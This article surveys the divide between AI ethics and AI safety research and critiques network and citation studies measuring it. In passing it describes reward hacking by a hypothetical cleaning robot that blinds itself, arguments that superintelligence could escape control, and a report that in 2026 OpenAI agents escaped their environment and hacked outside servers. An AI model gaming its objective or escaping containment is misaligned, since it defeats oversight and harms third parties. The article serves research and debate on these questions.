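# How AI ethics and AI safety research cite and ignore each other, and what this does to policy

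## The two communities and the dispute between them

AI ethics and AI safety are fields of research into the harm that artificial intelligence can do. AI ethics covers fairness, accountability, transparency and the social effects of AI systems, and centres on harms to identifiable groups, such as loan applicants whom an algorithm rejects because of their race. AI safety covers the prevention of unintended or dangerous behaviour in AI systems, from a cleaning robot that breaks a vase to a system that its makers can no longer control. Some AI safety researchers work on existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Part of the dispute is over whether AI safety consists only of this work.

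*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces both AI ethics and AI safety back to technology ethics, safety engineering, and science and technology studies, the branch of social science that examines how people make and use technology.

### How AI safety began

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made the founding arguments for AI safety. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky set out to describe a design that would make a machine of human or greater intelligence benevolent. Yudkowsky (2008) warned in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* that people overestimate how well they understand AI. The chapter appeared in a volume on global catastrophes that Bostrom co-edited. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, summarise Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* as arguing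 that AI far beyond human ability could turn out either very well or catastrophically. The stakes, on this argument, justify work on alignment, which means getting a system to pursue what people actually want, before anyone builds such AI. Yudkowsky is more pessimistic and expects any superintelligence that grows out of current methods to escape control and cause human extinction.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2011) opens with an example that could have come from a fairness researcher. A bank uses an algorithm to recommend mortgage applications for approval. The algorithm never sees an applicant's race, yet the approval rate for black applicants keeps dropping. If the algorithm is simple enough to inspect, an auditor may discover that it relies on the addresses of applicants who were born or once lived in poor areas, but if it is a complicated neural network,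 nobody may ever learn why the rate is dropping.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky then turn to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that is competent across many domains, as humans are. A toaster's engineer can picture in advance what will happen inside it. The programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, could not predict its individual moves and could only be confident that they would tend towards winning positions. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that people will have to verify what a general system is trying to do, because they cannot check its behaviour in every situation it might meet. They called the discipline that would handle all this "AI ethics".

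Most earlier writing on AI safety was philosophy. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) turned the subject into a programme for machine learning researchers. The paper covers only accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from poor design, and sorts them by where the design goes wrong. Its running example is an office-cleaning robot. The designer may have written down the wrong objective, so that the robot knocks over a vase because that is quicker (a negative side effect) or disables its own vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking). The designer may know the right objective but find it impractical to check often, as when the robot would have to ask people about every stray object before throwing it away (scalable oversight). The robot may also cause harm through how it learns, as when it experiments with putting a wet mop in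 an electrical outlet (safe exploration) or carries its office habits onto a factory floor (distributional shift).

Amodei and colleagues kept their distance from Bostrom's scenarios, writing that talk of superintelligence can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". Olah (2016) presented their paper to the public in the same spirit in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*. Amodei and colleagues also strongly supported work on fairness, privacy and security, which they listed among related problems near the end of the paper, and predicted "fruitful intersection" with their own. So one of the papers that set the technical agenda of AI safety called work on discrimination urgent but left it to other people, in a friendly division of labour.

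### How AI ethics began

AI ethics draws on critical theory, applied ethics and science and technology studies. Roytburg and Miller describe its core with the acronym FATE, which stands for fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. Fairness researchers look for bias in data and models. In a well-known 2018 study, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that the accuracy of commercial software that classifies faces by gender differed between groups of people. Accountability researchers study who answers for a harm, in law and within institutions. Transparency researchers try to make automated decisions understandable to the people they affect.

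Buolamwini and Gebru presented their study at a new conference, now called FAccT (the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency). FAccT and AIES (the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society) both started in 2018 and became the two main venues for AI ethics. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) counted 942 FAccT papers and 833 AIES papers up to July 2025. They found no peer-reviewed conference devoted to AI safety alone, so they assembled a comparable set of safety papers from an existing collection of peer-reviewed papers and from the output of 35 laboratories and individual researchers, much of which circulates as preprints and blog posts.

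The fields also explain failures differently. Safety researchers tend to suspect the objective that the designer gave the system. Ethics researchers tend to take a sociotechnical view, which considers an AI system together with the people and institutions that build it, use it and are affected by it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) illustrates the difference by comparing the categories of Amodei and colleagues with real failures.

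One of Raji and Dobbe's cases is the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car's operator was looking at a phone, so the crash resembles a textbook safety problem, a system without a supervisor. Uber's managers could review how operators behaved behind the wheel, but the US National Transportation Safety Board found that they "rarely did so". The Board blamed an inadequate safety culture. Raji and Dobbe conclude that accidents often originate in organisations, and that a vocabulary of objectives and training cannot describe this.

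Their sharper objection concerns intent. Amodei and colleagues define an accident as something the designer did not intend, but Raji and Dobbe point to companies that knowingly accept harm to others because the product benefits. Users sued Netflix, for example, over the exposure of private records in a contest to improve its recommendations. Such harm falls outside the definition of an accident, so it could remain even if engineers solved the five problems. Their short paper illustrates the point with a few cases but does not establish how common such failures are. Raji and Dobbe also grant that the existing safety vocabulary captures a range of what goes wrong in practice.

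### What "AI safety" should mean

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that research on biased lending should count as AI safety. Under their "Safety Conception", a research project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Many safety researchers would agree with this definition if asked, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini contend that the field often works from a different idea in practice.

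That idea is the Catastrophic Conception, according to which AI safety deals only or mainly with disasters from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini draw their evidence from how prominent researchers and organisations describe themselves. The AI Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers discuss their work, states that it exists foremost because misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has ever faced. Such evidence is better for showing how a field presents itself than what most of its members work on, and the mopping robot does not fit the Catastrophic Conception especially well. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also consider an Engineering Conception, which makes AI safety a branch of safety engineering. This definition would exclude theoretical work like that of Bostrom, one of the field's founders, because it does not use engineering methods.

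Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the broad definition by arguing that a definition of AI safety should explain what unites the research that everyone already calls AI safety, and that it should help to reduce harm. A definition can reduce harm indirectly, by influencing which projects get priority and which experts policymakers invite. If a narrow definition keeps people who study bias or surveillance out of policy discussions, that is a practical reason to change it. The broad definition still excludes some of AI ethics, including much work on power and legitimacy, and work on accountability that seeks justice for people whom AI has already harmed.

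Other labels are no better, and Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) explain the problems with each in *Views on AI aren't binary*. "Near-term" is a poor name for bias and discrimination, which will persist for the foreseeable future, and it can make the people who work on them sound short-sighted. "Long-term" flatters the people who apply it to themselves, and the problems it refers to may do serious damage within a decade. "Ethics" is misleading as the name of one side because concern for people in the distant future is also a position in moral philosophy. Reserving "safety" for extinction implies that a biased policing tool is not a safety problem for the people it targets. Johnson (2026) notes in *Measuring the Machine* that some people treat "alignment" as a third camp, while others treat it as part of ethics or safety.

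A study that measures the divide by counting papers must first sort them into categories, and Roytburg and Miller concede that different categories could give different numbers. Most such studies follow current usage, which puts fairness research under AI ethics and existential-risk research under AI safety.

### The quarrel becomes public

The disagreement predates the news coverage of it. Conn (2016) recounted in *Transcript*, the text of a Future of Life Institute podcast, that speakers at that year's White House symposia on AI kept insisting that talks should cover only short-term issues.

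In March 2023 the same institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter. It called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Some of the strongest criticism came from researchers who also wanted to restrain the AI industry. They objected that the letter drew attention to speculative risks and passed over harms the industry was already causing.

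Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, released the Statement on AI Risk. The one-sentence statement called for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, then the two most-cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Gebru objected that some of the people raising the alarm had put billions of dollars into these companies, and critics at Human Rights Watch wanted scientists to concentrate on known risks. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center, answered that bias and misinformation were urgent too and that societies can manage several risks at once.

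Bristow and colleagues collected what each side holds against the other. They write "Ethics" and "Alignment" with capital letters to mark that they are describing stereotypes, which they do not endorse. From the Ethics side come these complaints:

- Alignment researchers believe the industry's hype, and they attach probabilities to catastrophes without evidence.
- They are mostly highly educated white men from affluent backgrounds, who claim to speak for humanity and overlook what harms everyone else.
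- Their concerns grew out of a family of ideologies, including transhumanism and longtermism (roughly, the view that people in the far future count as much as people alive now), which some critics connect to eugenics.
- They have absorbed money and political access, while people who warned about biased algorithms struggled for funding and in some cases paid for it professionally.

Alignment researchers make fewer complaints in return. They say that AI ethics researchers dismiss the risk of uncontrollable AI without a sound argument, and that fixing only today's algorithms may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. They resent being ridiculed instead of given reasons, and calling a large language model "spicy autocorrect" is one of the milder examples. They also consider the charge about ideology unfair, because whether an AI system could escape control does not depend on the other beliefs of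 the people who worry about it.

Bristow and colleagues drew this list from essays, press articles and social media posts, so it shows what people have said in public but not how many of their colleagues agree. They withheld the first seven entries of their bibliography and the names of everyone who commented on drafts because they considered the subject delicate.

The accusations appear to stem from a disagreement about fact. Alignment researchers generally think that continued progress will eventually produce autonomous agents that nobody can control, while Ethics researchers think this very unlikely in the foreseeable future. This disagreement affects, among other things, how urgent each side considers the problem and whether it believes the other is speaking in good faith. The evidence has changed since 2024. In 2026 thousands of OpenAI's agents broke out of the closed environment in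 which they were running and hacked the servers of outside organisations, so at least a temporary loss of control is no longer hypothetical. This does not settle whether extinction is more likely. The two communities also differ in their values. Alignment researchers lean towards protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, while Ethics researchers lean towards protecting those who already carry the heaviest burdens.

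Bristow and colleagues nevertheless reject the picture of two camps. People disagree about open-source models, whether anyone can quantify intelligence, and how much companies profit from talk of extinction, and their answers do not divide neatly into two sides. Accelerationists, who want faster AI development, belong to neither camp, and neither do many security professionals or people in poorer countries whose main worry is access to the technology. The two supposed camps also have much in common, including distrust of technology companies and support for many of the same regulations. All of this can be true while the research literature still contains two clusters, because many people in the field may fall outside both.

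### Distraction and vagueness

Two arguments recur often enough to have names. Proponents of the distraction argument say that talent, money and attention are limited, that existential risks are improbable or at least unproven, and that AI is harming people now, marginalised people most of all. They conclude that whatever goes to existential risk is taken from the effort to help those people, and that fairness has to wait until someone has dealt with a speculative danger. Even if resources are limited, this conclusion can be false if concern about one risk brings new people and money into the study of AI harms generally. Researchers have begun to test whether it does (see "Whether talk of existential risk crowds out present harms").

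Roytburg and Miller call its counterpart the scoping argument. An engineer who asks an ethics researcher what to change may hear that the system should be more just or more inclusive. On this view, that advice may be right, but it doesn't specify a change to the model's architecture or training that the engineer could implement. Ethics researchers can reply that asking for such a change assumes the problem is technical. If the fault lies with managers who rarely checked on their drivers, as at Uber, training the model differently won't fix it.

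One argument is about how a society divides its effort and the other is about what makes advice usable, so both or neither could be sound.

### Four meanings of "divide"

Writers on this subject use "divide", "gap" and "schism" to mean several things. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mean a struggle over which concerns should receive scarce resources. Roytburg and Miller describe a schism and measure who publishes with whom. It helps to distinguish four meanings.

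**Not collaborating** means that researchers from the two fields do not write papers together. This is directly visible in author lists, but co-authorship is a poor measure of how ideas move between the fields, because researchers often borrow from people they have never worked with.

"Not citing" means that papers in one field leave the other field's papers out of their references. A citation is a weak sign of contact between the fields. For example, Amodei and colleagues cite research on fairness to say that their own paper is about something else.

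Not reading the other field's work is the hardest kind of ignoring to observe. Researchers can read widely in the other field without citing any of it, or cite a paper after glancing at the abstract, so evidence about reading has to come from asking them or closely studying what they write.

**Disagreeing** means holding incompatible views about which risks are real, what counts as evidence or what should come first. Silence on a subject does not establish disagreement, since a paper on mortgage lending may leave out loss of control only because it never came up.

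Researchers can read and cite each other's work without agreeing or collaborating. Raji and Dobbe read *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* closely and cited it, but they disagreed with it and wrote their response without any of its authors. Their paper is therefore evidence of contact between the two communities if we count citations, but of separation if we count joint papers.

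## Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller measured how often researchers in AI ethics and AI safety write papers together, using the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025. Their main result is that 83.1% of the links between co-authors join two people from the same field, and they conclude that the divide is structural. Their data contain signs of separation, but the 83.1% is hard to interpret, mainly because over half of the researchers it covers had used the vocabulary of both fields.

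### Sorting the papers

Four of the twelve venues are general conferences on machine learning or AI (ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and AAAI), and five publish research on language processing. The other three are FAccT and AIES, which cover ethics, and SaTML, which covers secure and trustworthy machine learning. The twelve venues published 102,329 papers in this period, most of which have nothing to do with ethics or safety.

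Roytburg and Miller removed the irrelevant papers in two steps. They first searched for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "jailbreaking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias" and "facial recognition". They compiled both lists by hand from surveys of each field. On a test set of 225 papers, the search found 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but its false positive rates were 41% and 56%.

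Roytburg and Miller therefore used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to filter the 11,831 papers that matched a keyword, keeping those whose title and abstract showed that their main topic was AI ethics or AI safety. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. The yearly number rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024. The figure for 2025 is lower because two of the largest conferences had not yet released their proceedings. Two people checked 120 of the model's classifications, and one agreed with 109 of them and the other with 113. Roytburg and Miller also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.925 between the two people. Kappa is meant to correct for chance agreement, but 0.925 is exactly 111 out of 120, which seems to be the plain rate of agreement, so the real kappa would be lower. The filter still looks accurate enough.

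The labels are weaker than the filter because Roytburg and Miller went back to the keywords to decide which field a paper belonged to, even though the language model had returned a category for each one. A paper's score is the number of safety keywords it matches divided by the number it matches from both lists, so a paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75. They call a paper "pure" safety if it scores 1, "pure" ethics if it scores 0, and mixed otherwise. They counted 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and 609 mixed papers.

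Some of the keywords fit their lists badly. "Explainability" is a safety keyword, although explaining to an applicant why a bank refused her loan is a classic problem in AI ethics. The safety list also includes "testing", "validation" and "out-of-distribution", which are common terms among engineers with no interest in the dispute between the fields. On the ethics side, "hate speech" and "copyright" bring in a lot of ordinary language-processing research. The study therefore compares two vocabularies within machine learning, and many of the people in its safety group may never have thought about existential risk.

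To score each author, Roytburg and Miller combined the scores of all that author's papers. They then dropped everyone with only one paper in the collection, because the network would otherwise have been too sparse to analyse. Of the 4,564 authors who remained, 1,233 were classed as pure safety, 1,003 as pure ethics and 2,328 (51%) as mixed.

One keyword from the other list is enough to make an author mixed, and 51% of those who publish repeatedly are. That is lower than chance would produce, so researchers do specialise. Two papers drawn at random from the 6,442 would make a mixed author about 59% of the time, and a draw of three or more would do so more often.

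Feng and Kirkley (2020), in *Mixing Patterns in Interdisciplinary Collaboration Networks*, found something similar among 2,022 researchers who had published on AI in education. The field's variety came mostly from individuals with experience in several disciplines, and much less from teams of people with different backgrounds.

### Links within and between the fields

In a co-authorship network, a line joins two researchers who have written a paper together. Homophily is the share of lines that join members of the same group. Roytburg and Miller also drew a network of papers, in which a line joins two papers that share an author. Homophily was 83.1% in the author network and 71.2% in the paper network.

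The two networks differ partly because some prolific authors work in both fields. Someone with ten safety papers and ten ethics papers creates 100 cross-field links in the paper network, but only 90 links between papers in the same field. Roytburg and Miller infer that a small number of such people make the literature look more integrated than its authors are.

They also give separate figures for each field in the author network, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. The overall figure is higher than both because a link between a safety author and an ethics author counts against each field's own figure, but only once in the overall figure. For every 100 cross-field links, the percentages imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics. Safety's homophily is then 277 out of 377, ethics's is 214 out of 314, and the overall figure is 491 out of 591, or 83.1%.

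Measures of homophily, the tendency to work with similar people, mean little without a baseline. Feng and Kirkley found a real but small preference for co-authors from the same discipline. In their network, 81% of co-author pairs shared a main discipline, compared with 75% of pairs who had never written together. The second figure was high because most of the authors were computer scientists.

AI ethics and AI safety are closer to each other in size, so the baseline is lower. If the network contained only the 1,233 pure safety authors and the 1,003 pure ethics authors, and they chose co-authors without regard to field, about 30.4% of links would join two safety authors, since (1,233/2,236)² is 0.304, and about 20.1% would join two ethics authors. Together, that is about 51% same-field links, and the reported figure is 32 points higher. In Feng and Kirkley's network the difference was six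 points.

*The structure and function of complex networks*, a survey of the mathematics of networks, describes a coefficient that accounts for the baseline, where 0 means random mixing and 1 means that every link stays within a group. With two groups, the coefficient is the excess over the baseline divided by the largest possible excess. The published percentages imply a coefficient of about 0.66 for authors, calculated as (0.831 − 0.51)/(1 − 0.51), and about 0.40 for papers. Neither is close to complete separation. Some homophily is also normal, and Newman found it in many kinds of network in *Mixing patterns in networks*.

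Roytburg and Miller tested their figures against two null models, which are randomised versions of a network that show roughly what a measurement would be by chance. The label-shuffle model keeps every link in place and assigns the field labels to authors at random. In the rewiring model, each author keeps the same number of links, but to random people. They ran each model 1,000 times and report that the observed homophily was significant against both, with p-values far below 0.01.

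So chance would rarely produce homophily this high. But the p-value does not measure how much higher it is than in the randomised networks, and the tables do not give the average for those networks. Feng and Kirkley's six-point gap was also statistically significant.

### Where the mixed authors went

Mixed authors are the largest group in the author network, so the 83.1% figure depends heavily on how Roytburg and Miller counted links to them. Roytburg and Miller describe same-field links as those between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", but they do not explain how they counted links to mixed authors. The homophily section in their preprint's appendix has a heading but no text.

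Roytburg and Miller must either have left the mixed authors out or assigned each of them to a side. If mixed authors had formed a third group, links to them should have affected the totals. But the overall percentage follows from just three kinds of link (safety–safety, ethics–ethics and safety–ethics), as in the calculation of 491 out of 591. The same calculation works, to within rounding, for all ten sets of figures they published, which cover both networks and several stages of removing authors.

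Roytburg and Miller must have included some mixed authors in their homophily calculation. Every paper by a pure author matches the keywords of only one field, so a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have written together. A network of pure authors would therefore have a homophily of 100%, but about 17% of the links cross between fields. Perhaps Roytburg and Miller assigned mixed authors to a field according to whether their score was above or below one half.

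Many of the "safety" and "ethics" authors in the headline result may therefore have worked in both fields and merely lean towards one. The 51% baseline is also only a rough guide, because the calculation used only authors who had worked in a single field.

Co-authors also tend to end up with the same label even if they don't prefer their own field, because a joint paper counts towards both of their labels. Suppose that every researcher writes two papers with different teams, and that a coin toss decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics. Anyone with one paper of each kind gets a label by another coin toss. Two people who share a safety paper each have a three-in-four chance of the safety label, so the chance that their labels match is (3/4)² + (1/4)², or 62.5%.

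Shuffling the labels in this imaginary network would give about 50%. The extra 12.5 points would look like homophily, although nobody considered a co-author's field. The effect shrinks as people write more papers, but the study includes anyone with two. It could explain a good part of the gap between 51% and 83%, though probably not all of it. A fairer null model would shuffle the papers' labels and then recalculate the authors' labels.

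When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 authors with the most co-authors, homophily in the author network rose from 83.1% to 90.7%. They interpret this as the loss of people who connect the fields, which is plausible, since someone with many papers has had more chances to work in both. But the people who remain also have fewer papers, so their labels depend more on each paper they share, and this alone would raise homophily.

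Homophily in the paper network changed less, rising from 71.2% to 74.7%. It rose from 46.5% to 62.0% among safety papers but fell from 61.6% to 56.7% among ethics papers. Roytburg and Miller conclude that much of safety research's contact with other work is in papers by its best-connected authors.

### How many steps apart

The shortest path between two researchers is the smallest number of co-authorship links needed to connect them. Newman's *Who is the best connected scientist?* describes a game that mathematicians have long played with this idea. Someone who wrote a paper with the prolific mathematician Paul Erdős has an Erdős number of 1, a co-author of that person has a 2, and so on. The average Erdős number is about 4.7.

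Roytburg and Miller found that 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels. They take this as confirmation that something impedes contact between the fields. The appendix to their preprint gives the figures for pairs within each field as well:

| Steps | Safety–safety pairs connected | Ethics–ethics pairs connected | Safety–ethics pairs connected |
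|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

An ethics researcher is more likely to reach a randomly chosen safety researcher within five co-authorship steps than a randomly chosen colleague in ethics. Roytburg and Miller compare the cross-field figure with the average of the two fields, and it looks low because safety researchers are unusually well connected to each other, which raises that average. Within seven steps, the difference from the average is one percentage point and is no longer significant. Cross-field pairs are the least connected only at three steps, as one would expect if people mostly choose their immediate co-authors from their own field.

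The chance figure of 21.5% is also puzzling. Shuffling labels doesn't change the network, so it should give roughly the average for all the pairs in the comparison. If safety and ethics authors are present in the same proportions as the pure authors, the three five-step figures average about 18.6%. Against that average, the shortfall would be less than two points instead of nearly five. The chance figure may be higher because Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels among all 4,564 authors, including the mixed ones, who probably have more papers and therefore more connections. In that case, part of the shortfall is a difference between specialists and prolific authors.

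Roytburg and Miller also calculated distances weighted by repeated collaboration, so that two people with four joint papers are a quarter as far apart as two people with one. They again found safety–ethics pairs somewhat further apart than pairs within a field, but acknowledge that the average distances look similar.

### Bridge authors

A bridge author is a researcher who is on many of the shortest paths between the two fields. Roytburg and Miller ranked authors by number of co-authors and found that the top 1%, about 46 people, were on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors. The top 5%, about 228 people, were on 88.1%.

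They write in their abstract that 5% of *papers* are responsible for more than 85% of the bridging connections. This appears to be a slip, because the definition of the measure and the table of results both refer to authors. The caption of their first figure contains a similar mistake, giving 83.1% as the homophily of the literature when that is the value for authors.

Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few central people and would collapse without them. Their own null models give little support to this. The table shows the share of cross-field paths that pass through the top 5% of authors as they removed the best-connected ones:

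| Authors removed | Observed network | Shuffled labels | Rewired links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 50 | 84.9% | 82.5% | 63.4% |
| 100 | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 150 | 64.3% | 59.8% | 28.9% |
| 200 | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

With no authors removed, assigning the safety and ethics labels at random still produces a concentration of 86.4%. Almost all of the concentration therefore comes from how these researchers collaborate in general, and only 1.7 points come from who works on safety and who works on ethics. The rewired network is less concentrated, so something about the real pattern of teams contributes, but it would contribute just as much to the concentration of paths between any two random halves of the network.

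The same is true in physics. Newman studied a large archive of physics preprints and found that, on average, 64% of a scientist's shortest paths to other scientists pass through a single collaborator, and 98% pass through the top ten.

The evidence that these connections are fragile is also weak. Roytburg and Miller write that connectivity falls much faster in the observed network than in the null models. But after they removed 200 authors, the share of paths through the top 5% of authors had fallen less in the observed network (37 points) than in the null models (39 points with shuffled labels and 59 with rewired links). The share for the top 1% drops to zero after 100 authors are removed, but this also happens in both null models, presumably because the 46 people in the top 1% are among those removed.

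This share can fall because paths have disappeared or because they now run through less prominent people. The second would be a sign of resilience, so the share does not measure connectivity either. A test of fragility would need to count the safety–ethics pairs that no longer have any path between them, which the table does not report.

Shortest paths over-represent people with many co-authors, so they are a poor guide to who does cross-field work. Xie, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Feature analysis of multidisciplinary scientific collaboration patterns based on PNAS*, examined 52,803 papers in a journal that covers many sciences. They found that a considerable fraction of authors did interdisciplinary research, including people with few papers or few collaborators. The 2,328 mixed authors in Roytburg and Miller's data suggest that the same may be true in AI ethics and AI safety.

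A few people can also be central to a well-connected field. *What holds AI safety together?*, a post by social science PhD students on the forum LessWrong, maps the 1,815 people who wrote 200 AI safety papers. Over 95% of them belong to a single co-authorship network. Those with more than one affiliation, often because they moved between universities and companies in mid-career, make up less than 10% of all authors but over 60% of the quarter who most often lie on the shortest paths between other authors. The students collected the papers by hand from reading lists and landmark works, and readers of the post objected that 200 was too few.

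### Preprints and large teams

Roytburg and Miller leave preprints out of their study for three reasons. Preprints have not passed peer review, so they may not represent who takes part in a field. Many later appear at conferences and would be counted twice. Finally, nobody could search all of them without following links from known authors, which would distort a study of networks. Matching titles could prevent the double counting, but the last problem is serious.

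Excluding preprints affects the two fields unequally. The ethics conferences FAccT and AIES supply about a fifth of the 6,442 papers, but AI safety has no equivalent conference, which is why Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh included preprints. How the exclusion biases the result is unclear. The missing papers might mostly be safety researchers writing with each other, which would make the true homophily higher, or they might include joint work that never reached a conference.

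A few papers from large laboratories could also have a big influence on homophily, because links grow much faster than team size. A paper with three authors adds three links to a network, and a paper with 50 adds 1,225, all between people who share that paper's label. *What holds AI safety together?* gave each link less weight as the number of authors grew. Roytburg and Miller counted how often two people had written together, but they describe no adjustment for team size. They could check whether team size affects their result by giving every paper the same total weight.

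Other researchers can now run such checks, because the published version of the Roytburg and Miller study, which appeared in a conference proceedings on 15 July 2026, links to the code and the filtered data. The preprint had only promised them. The main results are identical in the two versions, and the published abstract is shorter but still refers to 5% of papers. The published version omits the appendix, which contained the keyword lists, the tests of the filters and the table in which ethics researchers are closer to safety researchers than to each other.

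### Why not citations?

Roytburg and Miller preferred co-authorship to citations because writing a paper together is the most direct sign of collaboration. They argue that citations are noisy, run in only one direction and imperfectly reflect how readers received a work. The students who mapped AI safety also chose co-authorship, partly because it is often unclear whether a citation expresses approval. According to Newman, most people who have written a paper together know each other, although this is not true of the huge teams in experimental physics.

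Roytburg and Miller accept that co-authorship misses other exchanges of ideas, and describe their results as a measure of social and institutional separation. They also conclude that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual, but a co-authorship network can't show whether two unlinked researchers disagree about everything or have never met.

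## How often each field cites, discusses and reads the other

Co-authorship misses much of the contact between two fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model read more than 3,500 papers and judge how far each one discusses the other field. On this measure, 95.4% are "disengaged". The figure is roughly right, but "disengaged" is misleading because the other field wasn't relevant to many of these papers. Nobody seems to have measured how often the two fields cite each other relative to their sizes, and there is even less evidence about what their members read.

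### Two scores for each paper

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection holds 1,775 ethics papers from FAccT and AIES and 1,780 safety papers, of which 1,397 came from the websites of laboratories and researchers. The results leave out 19 papers whose full text was not online.

The language model gave every paper two scores from 1 to 4. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh chose an even number of levels so that the model could not default to a middle score in uncertain cases.

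The engagement score measures how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions and arguments, or the tensions between the fields. A paper scores 1 if it never addresses the other field as a field, 2 if it names or cites that field in passing, 3 if the other field's positions are a major theme and 4 if they are the central topic. Shared subject matter does not count, so an ethics paper about training chatbots on human feedback scores 1 unless it also discusses what safety researchers think.

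The integration score measures how far a paper combines the concerns of both fields. A paper scores 1 if it stays within its own field or treats the other only as an opponent. It scores 2 if it acknowledges the other field's concerns but keeps them separate, 3 if it argues that the two sets of concerns are connected, and 4 if it builds a joint method, definition or proposal.

Scores of 3 and 4 count as high, which gives four modes:

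| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Low engagement** | Disengagement | Compartmentalized coexistence |
| **High engagement** | Radical confrontation | Critical bridging |

The labels don't fit the scores very well. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe radical confrontation as an effort to discredit the other side, but a careful critique gets the same label if it discusses the other field at length without joining the two sets of concerns. One of their examples is an ethics paper that makes an ordinary factual objection, arguing that fears about loss of control presume AI systems that work better than many real ones do.

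Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe compartmentalized coexistence as a polite division of labour, in which one group handles fairness and the other handles alignment. But a paper that acknowledges the other field's concerns and keeps them separate scores only 2 for integration, so it counts as disengaged. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* would probably count as disengaged too, because it supports fairness research but leaves it to other people.

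### What the papers do with the other field

| Mode | Ethics papers | Safety papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compartmentalized coexistence | 24 (1.36%) | 48 (2.71%) | 72 |
| Critical bridging | 21 (1.19%) | 38 (2.14%) | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | 26 (1.48%) | 6 (0.34%) | 32 |

All the other papers are disengaged. Ethics papers are more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, and a difference of 26 to 6 is too large to attribute to chance. Safety papers are more likely to fall into the other two modes, but this result is weaker. If three of the 38 safety papers that bridge the fields had scored lower, the difference in bridging would no longer be statistically significant.

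The language model also classified each paper by whether it refers to the other field or its literature at all, and labelled 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers as having no such reference. About 440 ethics papers and 710 safety papers have at least one, but only roughly one in six of those ethics papers and one in eight of those safety papers engage with the other field enough to fall outside the disengaged category.

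The difference between 75% and 60% may partly reflect how papers were classified and when they were published, rather than safety researchers being more open to ethics than the reverse. The instructions to the language model defined AI ethics to include privacy, transparency and fairness, so a safety paper with a single citation to a privacy paper could count. Ethics researchers writing in 2020 also had far less safety research to mention: *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) counted 34 safety papers at ten major conferences that year and 1,282 in 2025. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh do not break their percentages down by year, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to timing.

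Papers that discuss the other field often discuss values. Between a quarter and two fifths of the bridging and confrontational papers deal with reward modelling (training a system on a learned model of what people prefer), and similar shares deal with moral reasoning. Each topic appears in about 10% of disengaged papers. Bridging papers typically take a safety method such as reward modelling and examine whose values the system should learn. Confrontational papers question whether anyone can combine contested values into a single target.

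Even these papers rarely deny that a risk is real or that a remedy works. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model record the position that each of the 163 engaged papers took on the risks and remedies it discussed. Of 1,254 positions, 71% were endorsements, 26% were endorsements with conditions, and about 17, or 1.4%, were rejections. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not check this part of the coding against human judgement, and four fifths of the papers came from the two more conciliatory modes, so the result is weak evidence of how the fiercest critics argue.

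### Checking the language model

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh themselves scored all 172 papers that the language model had first placed outside disengagement, plus 100 disengaged papers chosen at random. Agreement (kappa) was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever the scores differed and changed their own score if persuaded. Kappa rose to 0.68 and 0.62, and the number of papers outside disengagement fell from 172 to 163.

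By the second round they had seen the model's answers and its arguments for them, so agreement was almost bound to rise, yet they call the final agreement substantial and describe the check as independent. The first pair of numbers better indicates whether a person and the model would reach the same score separately, and the agreement there is not very good.

The modes may still be more reliable than the scores. If Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted every one-point difference between the judges as a disagreement, some of the disagreements did not affect a paper's mode, because scores of 1 and 2 both count as low.

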